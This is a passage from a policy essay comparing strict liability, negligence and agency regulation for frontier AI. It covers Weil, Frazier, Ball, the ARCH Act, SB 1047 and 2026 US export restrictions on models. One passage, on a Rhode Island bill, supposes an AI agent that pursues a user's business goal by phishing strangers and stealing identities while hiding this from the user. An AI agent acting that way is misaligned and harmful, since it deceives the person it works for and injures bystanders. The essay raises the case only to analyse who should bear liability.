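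The point is weaker against an agency that refuses approval until a company shows that its model is safe, since the company then has a reason to find new ways to show it. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) answers that a company has limited incentive to keep improving a system once the agency has approved it, while liability continues for as long as the system can hurt someone.

### One model with ambiguous test results

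A hypothetical release decision shows how the two approaches differ. A company has finished a model, but tests gave conflicting results on whether its safeguards would stop a criminal from using it for a cyberattack. If the model is dangerous, releasing it now will lead to an attack that does $5 billion of damage, which the company can afford to pay. Releasing it now would earn $400 million before paying any damages. Six more months of testing would settle the question, but the company would then earn only $250 million if the model proved safe and nothing if it did not.

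| Company's estimate that the model is dangerous | Expected profit from releasing now | Expected profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $350 million | $248 million |
| 5% | $150 million | $238 million |
| 8% | $0 | $230 million |

These figures assume strict liability. The company releases the model if it estimates the danger at below about 3%, and otherwise waits. Under negligence, it would probably release the model in all three rows if it had run its industry's customary tests, because a court would be unlikely to call the release itself careless. Weil's argument in this example therefore depends on strict liability, which van der Merwe and colleagues regard as an open question.

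This example shows the winner's curse. Suppose several companies have similar models and the same test results, and the right estimate of the risk is 8%. A company that believes the risk is 1% will release its model and expect to make $350 million. On average it will make nothing, and it will have given up $230 million by not waiting. Compulsory insurance could prevent this, because an insurer that estimated the risk at 8% would charge at least $400 million for full coverage. But the company can get quotes from several insurers, and the lowest will tend to come from the one that most underestimates the risk, unless insurers allow for this in their prices.

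The law that creates an agency determines what it would decide. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes one possible federal regime. Each large developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for each kind of danger and which results would make it stop. Government examiners would run their own tests and inspect the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. They would check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework met federal standards. The rules would cover models that a company uses only internally, so the agency could act before a public release.

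This agency would probably make the company with the ambiguous model wait. ARI says that when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should stop until the dispute is resolved. If the standards did not cover the danger, senior officials could issue an emergency order, but it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which ambiguous tests would probably not provide. The company therefore has to prove its case under the ordinary rules, while the government has to prove its case under the emergency power.

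Waiting loses about $100 million if the right risk estimate for this model is 1%, and gains $230 million if it is 8%. If every ambiguous model were one of these two kinds, making all such companies wait would be the better policy if at least three in ten models were the riskier kind. An agency has to make some guess of this sort to write a sensible rule, which supports Weil's claim that regulators cannot avoid estimating the risk.

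Weil favors juries because they can look at how a model failed, but that knowledge comes too late for the decision to release it. The company has to rely on the same ambiguous tests as the agency, and what the jury learns later only makes the damages more accurate. A jury also sees only the models that hurt someone, whereas an agency can see them all. If three companies got the same odd test result and one of them later had trouble, the agency could warn the other two.

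This is close to the job that Ramakrishnan has since described for a regulator. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the regulator's chief task, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand how large the risks are. They do not say whether it should also approve models. They would regulate companies based on how much they spend on AI research or computing, because rules that cover only models trained with a certain amount of computing can miss dangerous ones. A bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from that year that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

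### Scholars who want approval first

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) go further than van der Merwe and colleagues by calling for government oversight and approval at every stage, from designing a system's objectives through training runs to deployment. They consider enforcement after the fact inadequate because courts are likely to be overworked, the responsible party may be hard to find, and penalties may be too small to deter. A mistake early in training may also be impossible to repair later. They cite an OpenAI experiment in which a coding error reversed the reward signal, so the model learned to produce the text people liked least. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

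When it is unclear whether a model is safe to release, their strongest argument is that waiting is easier to undo than releasing, because a society can speed up later but may not recover from a catastrophe. The argument has the most force when the developer publishes the model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. It has the least force when the model runs only on the developer's servers and can be switched off, though doing so would not undo an attack.

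Arbel and colleagues still want lawsuits, because an injured person can bring a danger to public attention faster by suing than by lobbying a legislature, and because the threat of liability gives developers a reason to test. But they warn that court filings could reveal sensitive details of how a model works, so they think judges should sometimes examine the evidence in private. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, also sees advantages in regulation for large-scale harms that are hard to trace, though she warns that it has its own problems. Coglianese and Crum (2025) doubt that either uniform rules or liability after the fact would work well for general-purpose AI, because one model can do so many different things.

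### What the government did in June 2026

The US government faced a similar decision in June 2026, without a blueprint like ARI's. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On June 12, after a US company warned officials of a way around the model's safeguards, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use Fable or Mythos, a version without safeguards that trusted organizations were using. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable on June 30, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

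No lawsuit could have taken a model off the market three days after its release, but the decision to do so had many of the faults that Weil fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes it as arbitrary, made without formal testing or an agreed threshold for what counts as too dangerous, and adds that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic makes its motives hard to judge. An executive order of June 2 had asked agencies only to design a voluntary process for working with developers before release, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*.

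The government handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more methodically. It first pushed OpenAI to limit access to approved organizations, then lifted the limits in July after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, so the agency relied on the company's knowledge as well as its own tests.

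Outsiders have trouble checking either decision. The Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The government had still not published its framework for reviewing models by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. A trial, unlike a settlement, would at least have produced public reasons.

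These cases show that an agency can act quickly without a published standard, but they do not test the regulation that van der Merwe and colleagues had in mind, which would have such standards behind it. In 2024 the three authors wanted tort law to fill the gap until meaningful regulation arrived. In 2026 ARI wrote that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. By van der Merwe and colleagues' own reasoning, then, tort law has a larger role for now than the word "subsidiary" suggests.

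### When one lab makes another hurry

Suppose the company with the ambiguous model estimates the danger at 5%, and a rival has just released a better model. If the company waits six months, it will now lose most of its customers and earn $50 million instead of $250 million. Waiting is then worth about $48 million to the company, while releasing now is still worth $150 million. Under strict liability, the rival's release therefore changes the company's more profitable choice from waiting to releasing now.

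The danger is the same, and the company would still pay for the whole $5 billion, but now it will lose $200 million of sales to the rival if it waits. The company counts that as a loss, but for society it is mostly a transfer from one firm to another. Liability makes a company count the harm it does to other people, but the company still counts sales lost to a rival as a cost. If the company releases the model and the attack follows, the company pays and the rival pays nothing, even though the rival's release helped bring the attack about.

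Weil acknowledges that his proposal would not cover some harms that a lab causes indirectly by speeding up its competitors. In his example, Meta publishes the weights of Llama 4, then a future model. If terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But suppose Chinese labs learn from Llama 4 and move closer to the frontier, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. Weil says it is "just not plausible" to hold Meta liable, because the chain from its release to the injury is too long. He suggests that this may justify regulating open releases directly. He also mentions international coordination and antitrust exemptions that would let labs agree to slow down together.

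In *The limits of liability*, Weil applies the same point to a lab that merely publishes information about a model's training. He also argues that liability handles safety research badly, because a discovery helps every lab and so each has too little reason to pay for it. Weil would support this research with prizes and public money, while Arbel and colleagues would also consider forcing AI companies to spend significant sums on it.

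An agency has an advantage here because it can make all the companies it regulates wait at once. The company in the example could then take six months without losing customers to a domestic rival. An order against a single company, like the one against Anthropic, does not have this effect and may even help its competitors. ARI's blueprint would set the same minimum standards for every large developer. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that such standards are needed because all three top developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years. Competition is a likely reason, though the shared behavior does not prove it.

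The advantage largely ends at the US border. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) notes that American labs also compete with Chinese models that anyone can download. Strict rules of either kind may push development abroad, and an American court can do little to a foreign developer with no assets in the United States. Weil suggests a treaty in which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts that it is feasible. Arbel and colleagues also want international agreements, but think the United States should not wait for them. The physicist Koonin (2026) is more pessimistic about regulating development at the global frontier, because he thinks compliance is much harder to verify for AI than it was for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

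## Liability when people disagree about the size of the risk: Weil against Frazier and Ball

Legislators struggle to write safety rules for frontier AI partly because experts disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Weil argued in a June 2025 exchange that liability can work without settling that disagreement. Kevin Frazier had argued in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that judges and state legislators lack the tools to manage AI risks and that Congress should stop each state from taking its own approach. Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author on entity-based regulation, had criticized liability that February on the grounds that the United States already tried this remedy in the second half of the twentieth century, with poor results.

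### One rule for two forecasts

Weil's argument appears in his reply to Frazier and in the comments that Weil and Arnold sent to a California working group. It has five premises:

1. Safety rules cost companies money from the day they take effect, and stricter rules cost more.
2. A legislature will therefore pass strict rules only if enough of its members agree that the risk is large.
3. On frontier AI, neither legislators nor the experts who advise them agree.
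4. Liability costs a company money only when its product harms someone, and the cost rises with the harm.
5. Someone who thinks the risk is small should therefore expect liability to cost little, and someone who thinks it is large should expect liability to make companies much more careful.

If the premises hold, people with very different forecasts can support the same liability rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that a skeptical senator expects one developer's models to do $5 million of harm a year to other people, while a worried senator expects $5 billion. A bill would require the developer to adopt safeguards that cost $500 million a year and prevent 80% of the harm.

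| | Skeptical senator | Worried senator |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm each year | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Harm the safeguards would prevent | $4 million | $4 billion |
| Net result of requiring them | Loss of $496 million | Gain of $3.5 billion |
| Expected damages under strict liability, without safeguards | $5 million | $5 billion |

The skeptic would have to raise her estimate 125-fold, to $625 million, before she thought the safeguards were worth their cost. She can accept strict liability without changing her mind, because she expects it to cost the developer $5 million a year. The worried senator can accept it because she expects a developer facing $5 billion in damages to buy the safeguards without being required to. Neither has to persuade the other, and if one of them turns out to be wrong, the amount the developer pays changes without a new vote. In Noema, Weil adds that liability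 slows AI development only when the expected damages approach the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down.

Regulation can be more flexible than the first premise suggests. A legislature could require the safeguards only for models that show a dangerous ability in tests, and a skeptic who expects no model to show it should expect that rule to cost little too. The senators would still have to agree beforehand on which tests count and what result triggers the duty, while liability requires only an injury and a lawsuit.

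### Where the disagreement returns

The fifth premise assumes that expected harm equals expected damages. Whether it does depends on how likely the harm is and how large it would be. The worried senator's figure of $5 billion a year could come from very different dangers, and a company worth $500 billion would respond differently to each.

| What the worried senator expects | Damages the company expects each year | Chance of at least one case within five years |
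|---|---|---|
| $5 billion of fraud every year | $5 billion | 100% |
| A 5% chance each year of a $100 billion cyberattack | $5 billion | 23% |
| A 0.1% chance each year of a $5 trillion disaster | $500 million | 0.5% |

The argument works for the fraud, because even a developer that shared the skeptic's forecast would learn within a year, at its own expense, that the forecast was wrong. For the cyberattack, such a developer would skip the safeguards, and there is a 77% chance that no attack would occur within five years to change its mind. For the disaster, even a developer that agreed with the worried senator would skip the safeguards. It can lose no more than the $500 billion it is worth, so the safeguards would save it $400 million a year in expected damages and cost $500 million.

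Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Weil how much of the danger comes from bad incentives and how much from developers who misjudge the risk. Weil's example of a bad incentive was a system with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of earning its maker $100 billion. At the value per life used earlier, the expected loss to the world is $80 billion, while the company's expected gain is $50 billion. Liability is aimed at a company that understands this and gambles anyway. For a company that does not believe the risk is that high, Weil relies on compulsory insurance to bring in someone more cautious.

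But the coverage a regulator requires depends on its estimate of the worst a system could do. The skeptical senator would ask for a few million dollars of coverage, and the worried one for as much as the market sells. Punitive damages raise the same difficulty. In the earlier near-miss example, an expected catastrophe cost of $1 billion led to an award of $100 billion. At the same trial, another expert who thought the catastrophe a thousand times less likely could testify that the same formula gives $100 million.

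Weil told AXRP that this objection is fair as far as it goes, and that the framework needs much more technical work. He argues that regulators also need an estimate of the risk, and must know what companies should do about it as well. That is an advantage for liability, but a smaller claim than the one in the five premises. The skeptical senator accepted liability because she expected few injuries and small awards. If one modest injury can lead to an award based on someone else's estimate of a catastrophe, she has roughly the same reason to oppose liability as she had to oppose the mandate.

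Filan suggested a formula that leaves juries little discretion. Weil would accept one if its inputs were easy to estimate, and said a legislature could write it into a statute. Legislators would then have to agree on the formula's constants, so the dispute would return to the legislature. Weil doubts anyone could write a good enough formula yet.

Weil and Arnold say that the case for liability is particularly strong for extreme risks, because nobody yet knows which precautions to require. That is a good reason to doubt detailed rules, but liability doesn't avoid the disagreement about the size of the risk, since Weil needs insurance minimums and punitive damages for extreme risks. His argument works best for harm that happens often enough for a developer to learn from it and is small enough for the developer to pay for.

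### Frazier's objections and Weil's replies

Frazier mainly objects to who would make the decisions. Social norms around AI are still forming, he writes, and judges without technical training could shape its development in ways nobody intended. State attorneys general may lack the expertise to enforce new laws, and qualified independent auditors are scarce. When he wrote, legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI-related bills, mostly in the states. Companies could face duties to provide "reasonable protections" or avoid "unreasonable risk" before anyone had agreed what those words require or which company in the chain has to meet them. Small labs often lack the compliance teams that large labs have to handle this. Frazier also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safer products.

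He wanted Congress to preempt substantive state regulation of AI, and the House had just passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on many such laws. The Senate removed the moratorium the following month.

Weil agrees that governments know little about AI risk, but he sees this as a reason to favor liability, the same argument he made against van der Merwe and colleagues. It is a stronger reply to Frazier's point about agencies than to his point about courts. Under strict liability, a jury does not have to decide what a careful lab would have done, but it still has to decide whether the model caused the injury, which can be the hardest technical question in the case.

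Weil and Frazier also agree that negligence is a poor fit for frontier AI. Frazier worries that "reasonable" is too vague a standard for a field without settled practices. Weil worries that courts will apply it too narrowly, since after a car accident they ask whether the driver was speeding but not whether he needed an SUV.

Weil thinks strict liability avoids both problems and also answers the worry about fifty different state laws. Because it prescribes no precautions, it has no compliance requirements that could differ between states. He has a point, since a company can pay damages in two states but may be unable to obey both states' safety rules. But states can still differ on which harms count, who is liable and how much a victim can collect, and a small developer would need lawyers to work out those differences. Weil accepts that there is a case for federal AI liability rules.

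Their sharpest disagreement is over a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that Weil helped design. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer skipped a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. Under the bill they would have to prove two things:

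- The agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it.
- Neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

The developer would then be liable. Because some torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended, the bill would let a court presume that the AI had whatever mental state the court would infer from the same conduct in a person. The developer could try to rebut that presumption.

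Frazier objects that a developer could be liable even after taking considerable care, and that the presumption makes it much easier for plaintiffs to win. Weil replies that when an AI system wrongfully harms innocent people, someone should be liable, and that it should be the developer if everyone else in the chain is innocent. This is easy to apply to the phishing case because everyone agrees that identity theft is wrong. But if an agent gave a stranger bad medical advice, the jury would have to decide whether a careful human would have given it. That is again a question of reasonable care, but about the model's conduct instead of the developer's. Juries have much more experience with that question than with how to train a model, so the bill would still make their job easier.

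### Ball's warning from the twentieth century

Ball objects on historical grounds. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how Americans once settled most questions of who pays for an accident by contract, with tort law filling the gaps. This arrangement worked badly once people bought cars, drugs and electrical appliances from large corporations on take-it-or-leave-it terms. Proving that a manufacturer was careless was often nearly impossible, and a court could dismiss the case if the buyer had contributed to the accident in any way.

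In the mid-twentieth century, judges and scholars including Roger Traynor, Guido Calabresi and William Prosser set out to fix this. They broadened negligence and began to apply strict liability to products, even where a contract said otherwise. They expected manufacturers to invest in safety, buy insurance and compete in a "race to the top". Ball points out that AI liability advocates now make nearly the same argument.

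Ball thinks the results were mostly bad. Medical malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. Daycare centers and towns struggled to get insurance, and towns closed recreation programs and took diving boards out of swimming pools. Vaccine makers left the US market. Borrowing from the writer Peter Huber, Ball compares the system to a casino because most plaintiffs still lose while a few win enormous sums.

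Rising malpractice premiums for doctors are weak evidence against strict product liability, Ball's target, because malpractice suits depend on negligence. Yet Ball suggests that AI policy might do better to rely on negligence, with its more lenient standard of reasonable care. He also added a correction noting that, since 1998, the American Law Institute's guidance to judges has treated design defects more like negligence. When Ball told a reader that strict product liability was unique to the United States, the reader pointed to Britain's Consumer Protection Act of 1987.

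His best example is the weedkiller Roundup. A hose broke and soaked Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper, with it, and doctors diagnosed him with cancer a few months later. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million, which was reduced to $21 million on appeal. About 154,000 other suits have cost Monsanto and its parent company Bayer more than $10 billion. Ball says the Environmental Protection Agency, the European Commission and the World Health Organization all consider the chemical unlikely to cause cancer. That overstates the agreement, because the WHO's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Still, a person who trusted the EPA would have expected liability for Roundup to cost almost nothing.

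This is the most damaging objection to the fifth premise. The skeptical senator's forecast of $5 million in damages holds only if courts rarely blame a developer for harm it did not cause. Even if the developer won every case, a thousand groundless suits a year, each costing $500,000 to defend, would cost it $500 million, as much as the mandate she voted against. She may also suspect that courts are biased against new technology. In an experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

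Weil and Arnold expect groundless suits to be least common where the event that triggers liability is clear and rare, as with extreme harms. They expect more where people often get hurt even when everyone is careful, as in medicine, and they concede there may be a case for limiting liability there. That exception could cover a lot of what chatbots do, because many sick and unhappy people use them and some would come to harm whatever the chatbot told them.

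### Contracts, and the people who never signed one

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball argues that software has mostly escaped tort law because the harm was rarely physical, nobody could say what a careful programmer does, and users agreed to terms that disclaimed all liability. He doubts this will last. Snap had already been sued over a filter that showed users how fast they were driving, and Character.AI had been sued too. Ball does not defend the status quo and considers several compromises, including immunity for companies that meet outside standards, an idea he later developed into a proposal for private governance.

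The idea he seems to like most is a return to contracts. When a business uses an AI agent, its own AI would negotiate terms with the developer's AI, based on an estimate of the risk. A florist might get much more generous protection from losses than a hospital. Developers that took part would be immune from tort suits. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and require developers to publish basic information about their models.

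Weil largely accepts this when the injured person is a customer, but objects when it is someone else. He and Arnold would give developers, users and the companies between them wide latitude to divide liability by contract. A customer who loses money can complain, demand compensation or switch to a competitor, but a stranger whose identity an agent has stolen can do none of these because she never had a relationship with the company.

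A reader named Cullen made this objection under Ball's essay on Hyperdimensional. He added that even willing parties need to know who would pay if they signed nothing, because that determines what terms they will accept. If a careless developer owes a bystander nothing, it has no reason to offer her anything. Ball replied that AI safety advocates talk almost entirely about bystanders, and that contracts can help some of them. His scheme could, for instance, require the contract to include compensation for third parties. But a legislature would have to write that requirement, and in doing so it would decide how much bystanders can collect, which is close to writing a liability rule.

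Ball accepts that contracts would not handle a catastrophe such as an accidental pandemic. He does not think tort would do much better, because managers tend to ignore risks that extreme rather than spend money on them. For these he suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards limited to catastrophic risks. He also predicts that lawyers would stretch any statute about catastrophes to cover ordinary accidents. Cullen, too, has some doubt that negligence can manage extreme risks, and names this as a central difference between himself and Weil. The three are closer on catastrophes than on everyday harm, since none of them thinks ordinary negligence suits would be enough to deal with catastrophes.

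### Does liability slow innovation?

Much of Ball's argument, and some of Frazier's, depends on the claim that liability discourages useful inventions. Researchers have tested this claim mainly in medicine, with mixed results.

The oldest large study, by Viscusi and Michael Moore, is some evidence against Ball's position. It compared large US firms in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research relative to their size. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, explain that liability can raise the return on inventing safer products. But the correlation could also arise because firms that do a lot of research launch more untried products and may pay higher premiums as a result.

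Changes in state law provide a better test. *Physician liability and medical innovation*, by Galasso and Luo, compares medical-device patents across US states from 1985 to 2005, when some states capped what patients could collect for pain and suffering. Patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower under the caps, according to a draft of *Tort Reform and Innovation*, which is the opposite of what we would expect if liability stifled invention. In the published version, Galasso and Luo (2017) found the largest effect in the fields where doctors were most likely to face a malpractice claim, probably because doctors who fear suits buy devices that make mistakes less likely. By analogy, hospitals and banks that had to pay for an AI system's errors might be willing to pay more for a reliable one.

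These suits were against the doctors who used the devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied suits against manufacturers, using data on 45 leading device firms between 1995 and 2020. While a major case was under way, which took about seven years on average, the firm was about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new product of the same type. Competitors that made the same type of device also slowed down, though by less. Results were similar for two legal changes that made suits more or less likely, so it is less plausible that struggling products explain both the lawsuits and the drop in applications.

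But the damage was limited. Firms kept introducing other types of device, their patenting did not slow, and new applications recovered soon after the case ended. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer than earlier ones. This is evidence against Ball's doubt that tort liability makes companies more careful, at least for the ordinary injuries that medical devices cause.

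These limits may not carry over to frontier AI. A company sued over its hip implants can still sell heart valves, but a lab sued over its flagship model has no separate product line to rely on, because the same model does almost everything. A seven-year slowdown would also be longer than the time ChatGPT has existed.

The strongest evidence for Ball comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer and had far more money. Similar suits followed against the companies that supplied silicone for breast implants. Suppliers of both materials began to withdraw from the implant market, including from devices that had caused no trouble.

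Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices after 1990. American firms also did worse than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability unless they helped design or make the implant, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. The estimated cost of the lost devices was at least $4.1 billion a year, before counting any benefit from fewer failures.

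The evidence on vaccines, one of Ball's main examples, is less direct. The economist Amy Finkelstein found that clinical trials for new vaccines rose 2.5-fold after three policies meant to increase the use of existing ones. This shows that manufacturers respond to expected profits, but it does not isolate the effect of lawsuits.

Like DuPont, a frontier lab sells a general-purpose input to many smaller companies. Some of them would go bankrupt if their products hurt people, and the victims would then sue the lab. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. A lab that feared such suits might refuse to serve medical start-ups while its own research continued at full speed, as DuPont's did. Strict liability would then deprive the public of some of the most useful applications of AI without slowing frontier research.

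But copying the 1998 exemption would be a mistake. DuPont had little control over how an implant worked, whereas a lab largely determines how its model behaves inside a customer's product. The lab could make the model safer for all its customers at once, and an exemption would remove a reason to do so.

The studies also don't show whether society lost anything when a product never reached the market. If a company cancels a launch because the expected damages exceed the profit, society is usually better off, but perhaps not when much of the benefit would go to people who pay nothing for it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes those benefits into account. The subsidies that Weil favors are better targeted, because excusing companies from accident costs rewards dangerous projects along with useful ones. But a legislature would have to pass both the liability rule and the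 subsidies, and setting the size of the subsidies would require another estimate that people disagree about.

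## Strict liability written as a statute: the Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published a model bill that any US state could adopt by filling in its own name. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), or ARCH Act, would apply strict liability to frontier AI companies only for disasters. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm without proof that it was at fault. A legislature writing such a law has to decide which companies and harms it covers and which defenses it allows.

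The Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and a presumption of negligence for those a step below, whose developers would have to prove they had been careful. The institute's 2026 bill has no lower tier, and whether a developer pays depends on how many people its model hurts.

### Which companies, and which disasters

The bill applies to a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. This threshold is in brackets, so a state can change it. The bill defines a frontier model as one that can do at least two kinds of mental work, such as language and planning, and is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

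The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short summary for legislators, describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill itself, the ARCH Act, applies that threshold to the company instead of the model. It therefore covers a small but capable model like o1-mini, which California's SB 1047 (2024) would have missed, if the model's maker has also trained one above the threshold. It does not cover companies that have never crossed the threshold, however dangerous their models are.

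Any one of four results counts as catastrophic harm:

- 100 or more deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

At $10 million per life, 100 deaths come to $1 billion, so the first and last thresholds are about equal. The infrastructure threshold has no number. Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models.

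Victims must prove that the harm crossed a threshold, that the model caused it, and that the defendant is a frontier developer that helped to build or release the model. They do not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The company cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or did something unexpected. The case also needs a link to the state, but it is enough that people could use the model there, even if every victim lived elsewhere. A court might well refuse to apply one state's law that broadly.

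Causation is the main defense left. The institute's example of a catastrophe is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon, but a person would still have to release the weapon. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) warned that courts may treat a criminal's deliberate act as breaking the link between the developer and the harm. The ARCH Act prevents a developer from avoiding liability by blaming the AI, but the developer could still argue that the criminal caused the harm. SB 1047 covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model. Adding "materially enabled" to the ARCH Act would make it much more likely to cover the bioweapon example.

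### One accident with two death tolls

Suppose a small firm uses a frontier lab's model to set the doses on hospital drips. After an update, the model sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams, and 102 patients die over five months before anyone notices the error. Each family's loss is $4 million. The firm has $20 million and has agreed in its contract with the lab to cover any claim against the lab.

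Under the ARCH Act, the lab owes the families $408 million, however well it tested the update. It cannot shift this cost to the small firm by contract, because the Act voids any agreement that makes someone else cover a frontier developer's liability. The Act also voids clauses that force victims into arbitration or limit what they can collect. The firm and the hospitals owe nothing under the Act, but the families could still sue them for negligence, and the lab could perhaps recover a share from them under the state's ordinary rules for dividing damages.

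The state's attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm was to critical infrastructure. The bill does not define a violation, so the maximum penalty would be $5 million if the update counted as one violation and $510 million if each death did.

Suppose a nurse spots the error sooner and only 98 patients die. The families have lost $392 million, but the ARCH Act no longer applies, so they have to prove negligence or a product defect. If they have a 30% chance of doing so, the lab expects to pay about $118 million. The last four deaths therefore add about $290 million to its expected liability. The lab can also enforce its contract with the small firm, because the Act voids only promises about liability under the Act, and recover up to the firm's $20 million.

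Such a sharp threshold gives both sides a reason to dispute the death count. The patients were already ill, and if the lab persuades a jury that three of the 102 would have died anyway, the toll falls to 99 and every family loses its claim under the Act. The families in the 98-death case would look for two more deaths, such as those of two people killed by errors in the lab's chatbot within the same twelve months. A company with hundreds of millions of users might reach 100 deaths in a year without any single disaster, if courts accepted that its models caused them. The twelve-month rule makes it easier for lawyers to stretch the Act to ordinary accidents, as Ball feared.

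The 98 families could also argue that strict liability applies to harm of any size. The ARCH Act declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law, in a sentence that mentions no threshold, and another clause preserves all common-law claims. A lawyer could say that the legislature has now made the classification that Weil expected judges to resist. The institute's summary describes the activity as ultra-hazardous only when it causes catastrophic harm, so the institute probably did not intend this result, but a court would start with the text of the bill.

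The institute seems to intend a companion bill for smaller harms. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would establish that a frontier model is a product and its developer a manufacturer. It sets no minimum harm, and it voids the same kind of contract, so the lab could not make the small firm reimburse it. The families would have to show a defect. But the lab would have to keep its test results and logs for six years, and if it could not produce them, the court could assume they were unfavorable.

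Neither bill requires insurance or provides extra damages for near misses, the other two parts of Weil's framework. If the nurse had caught the error after ten deaths, the lab would owe nothing under the ARCH Act, even if the same flaw could have killed thousands. The judgment-proof problem also remains, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. The Act therefore changes a company's incentives mainly for disasters that exceed the threshold but cause no more damage than the company can pay for.

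### SB 1047, a duty of care that the state would enforce

The California Legislature had chosen a negligence standard in its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely and had to write and follow a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to have a yearly outside audit.

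Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or similar weapons, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little supervision, if the same conduct by a person would have been a crime involving at least gross negligence. The hospital accident might not have qualified, since misreading a unit is usually an ordinary mistake. The bill did not put a number on "mass casualties", so the difference between 98 and 102 deaths would not have mattered.

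Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for failing in these duties. In judging whether the developer took reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The penalty for a first violation was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. If that computing cost $500 million, the cap would have been $50 million, about an eighth of what the hospital families lost. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and the families would have kept their ordinary right to sue for negligence.

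SB 1047 had an advantage over the ARCH Act because it would have let the state go to court before anyone died. The attorney general could have sought a penalty or a court order over a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The ARCH Act also mentions court orders, but a company doesn't violate it until the disaster has happened, so it is hard to see what a judge could forbid beforehand.

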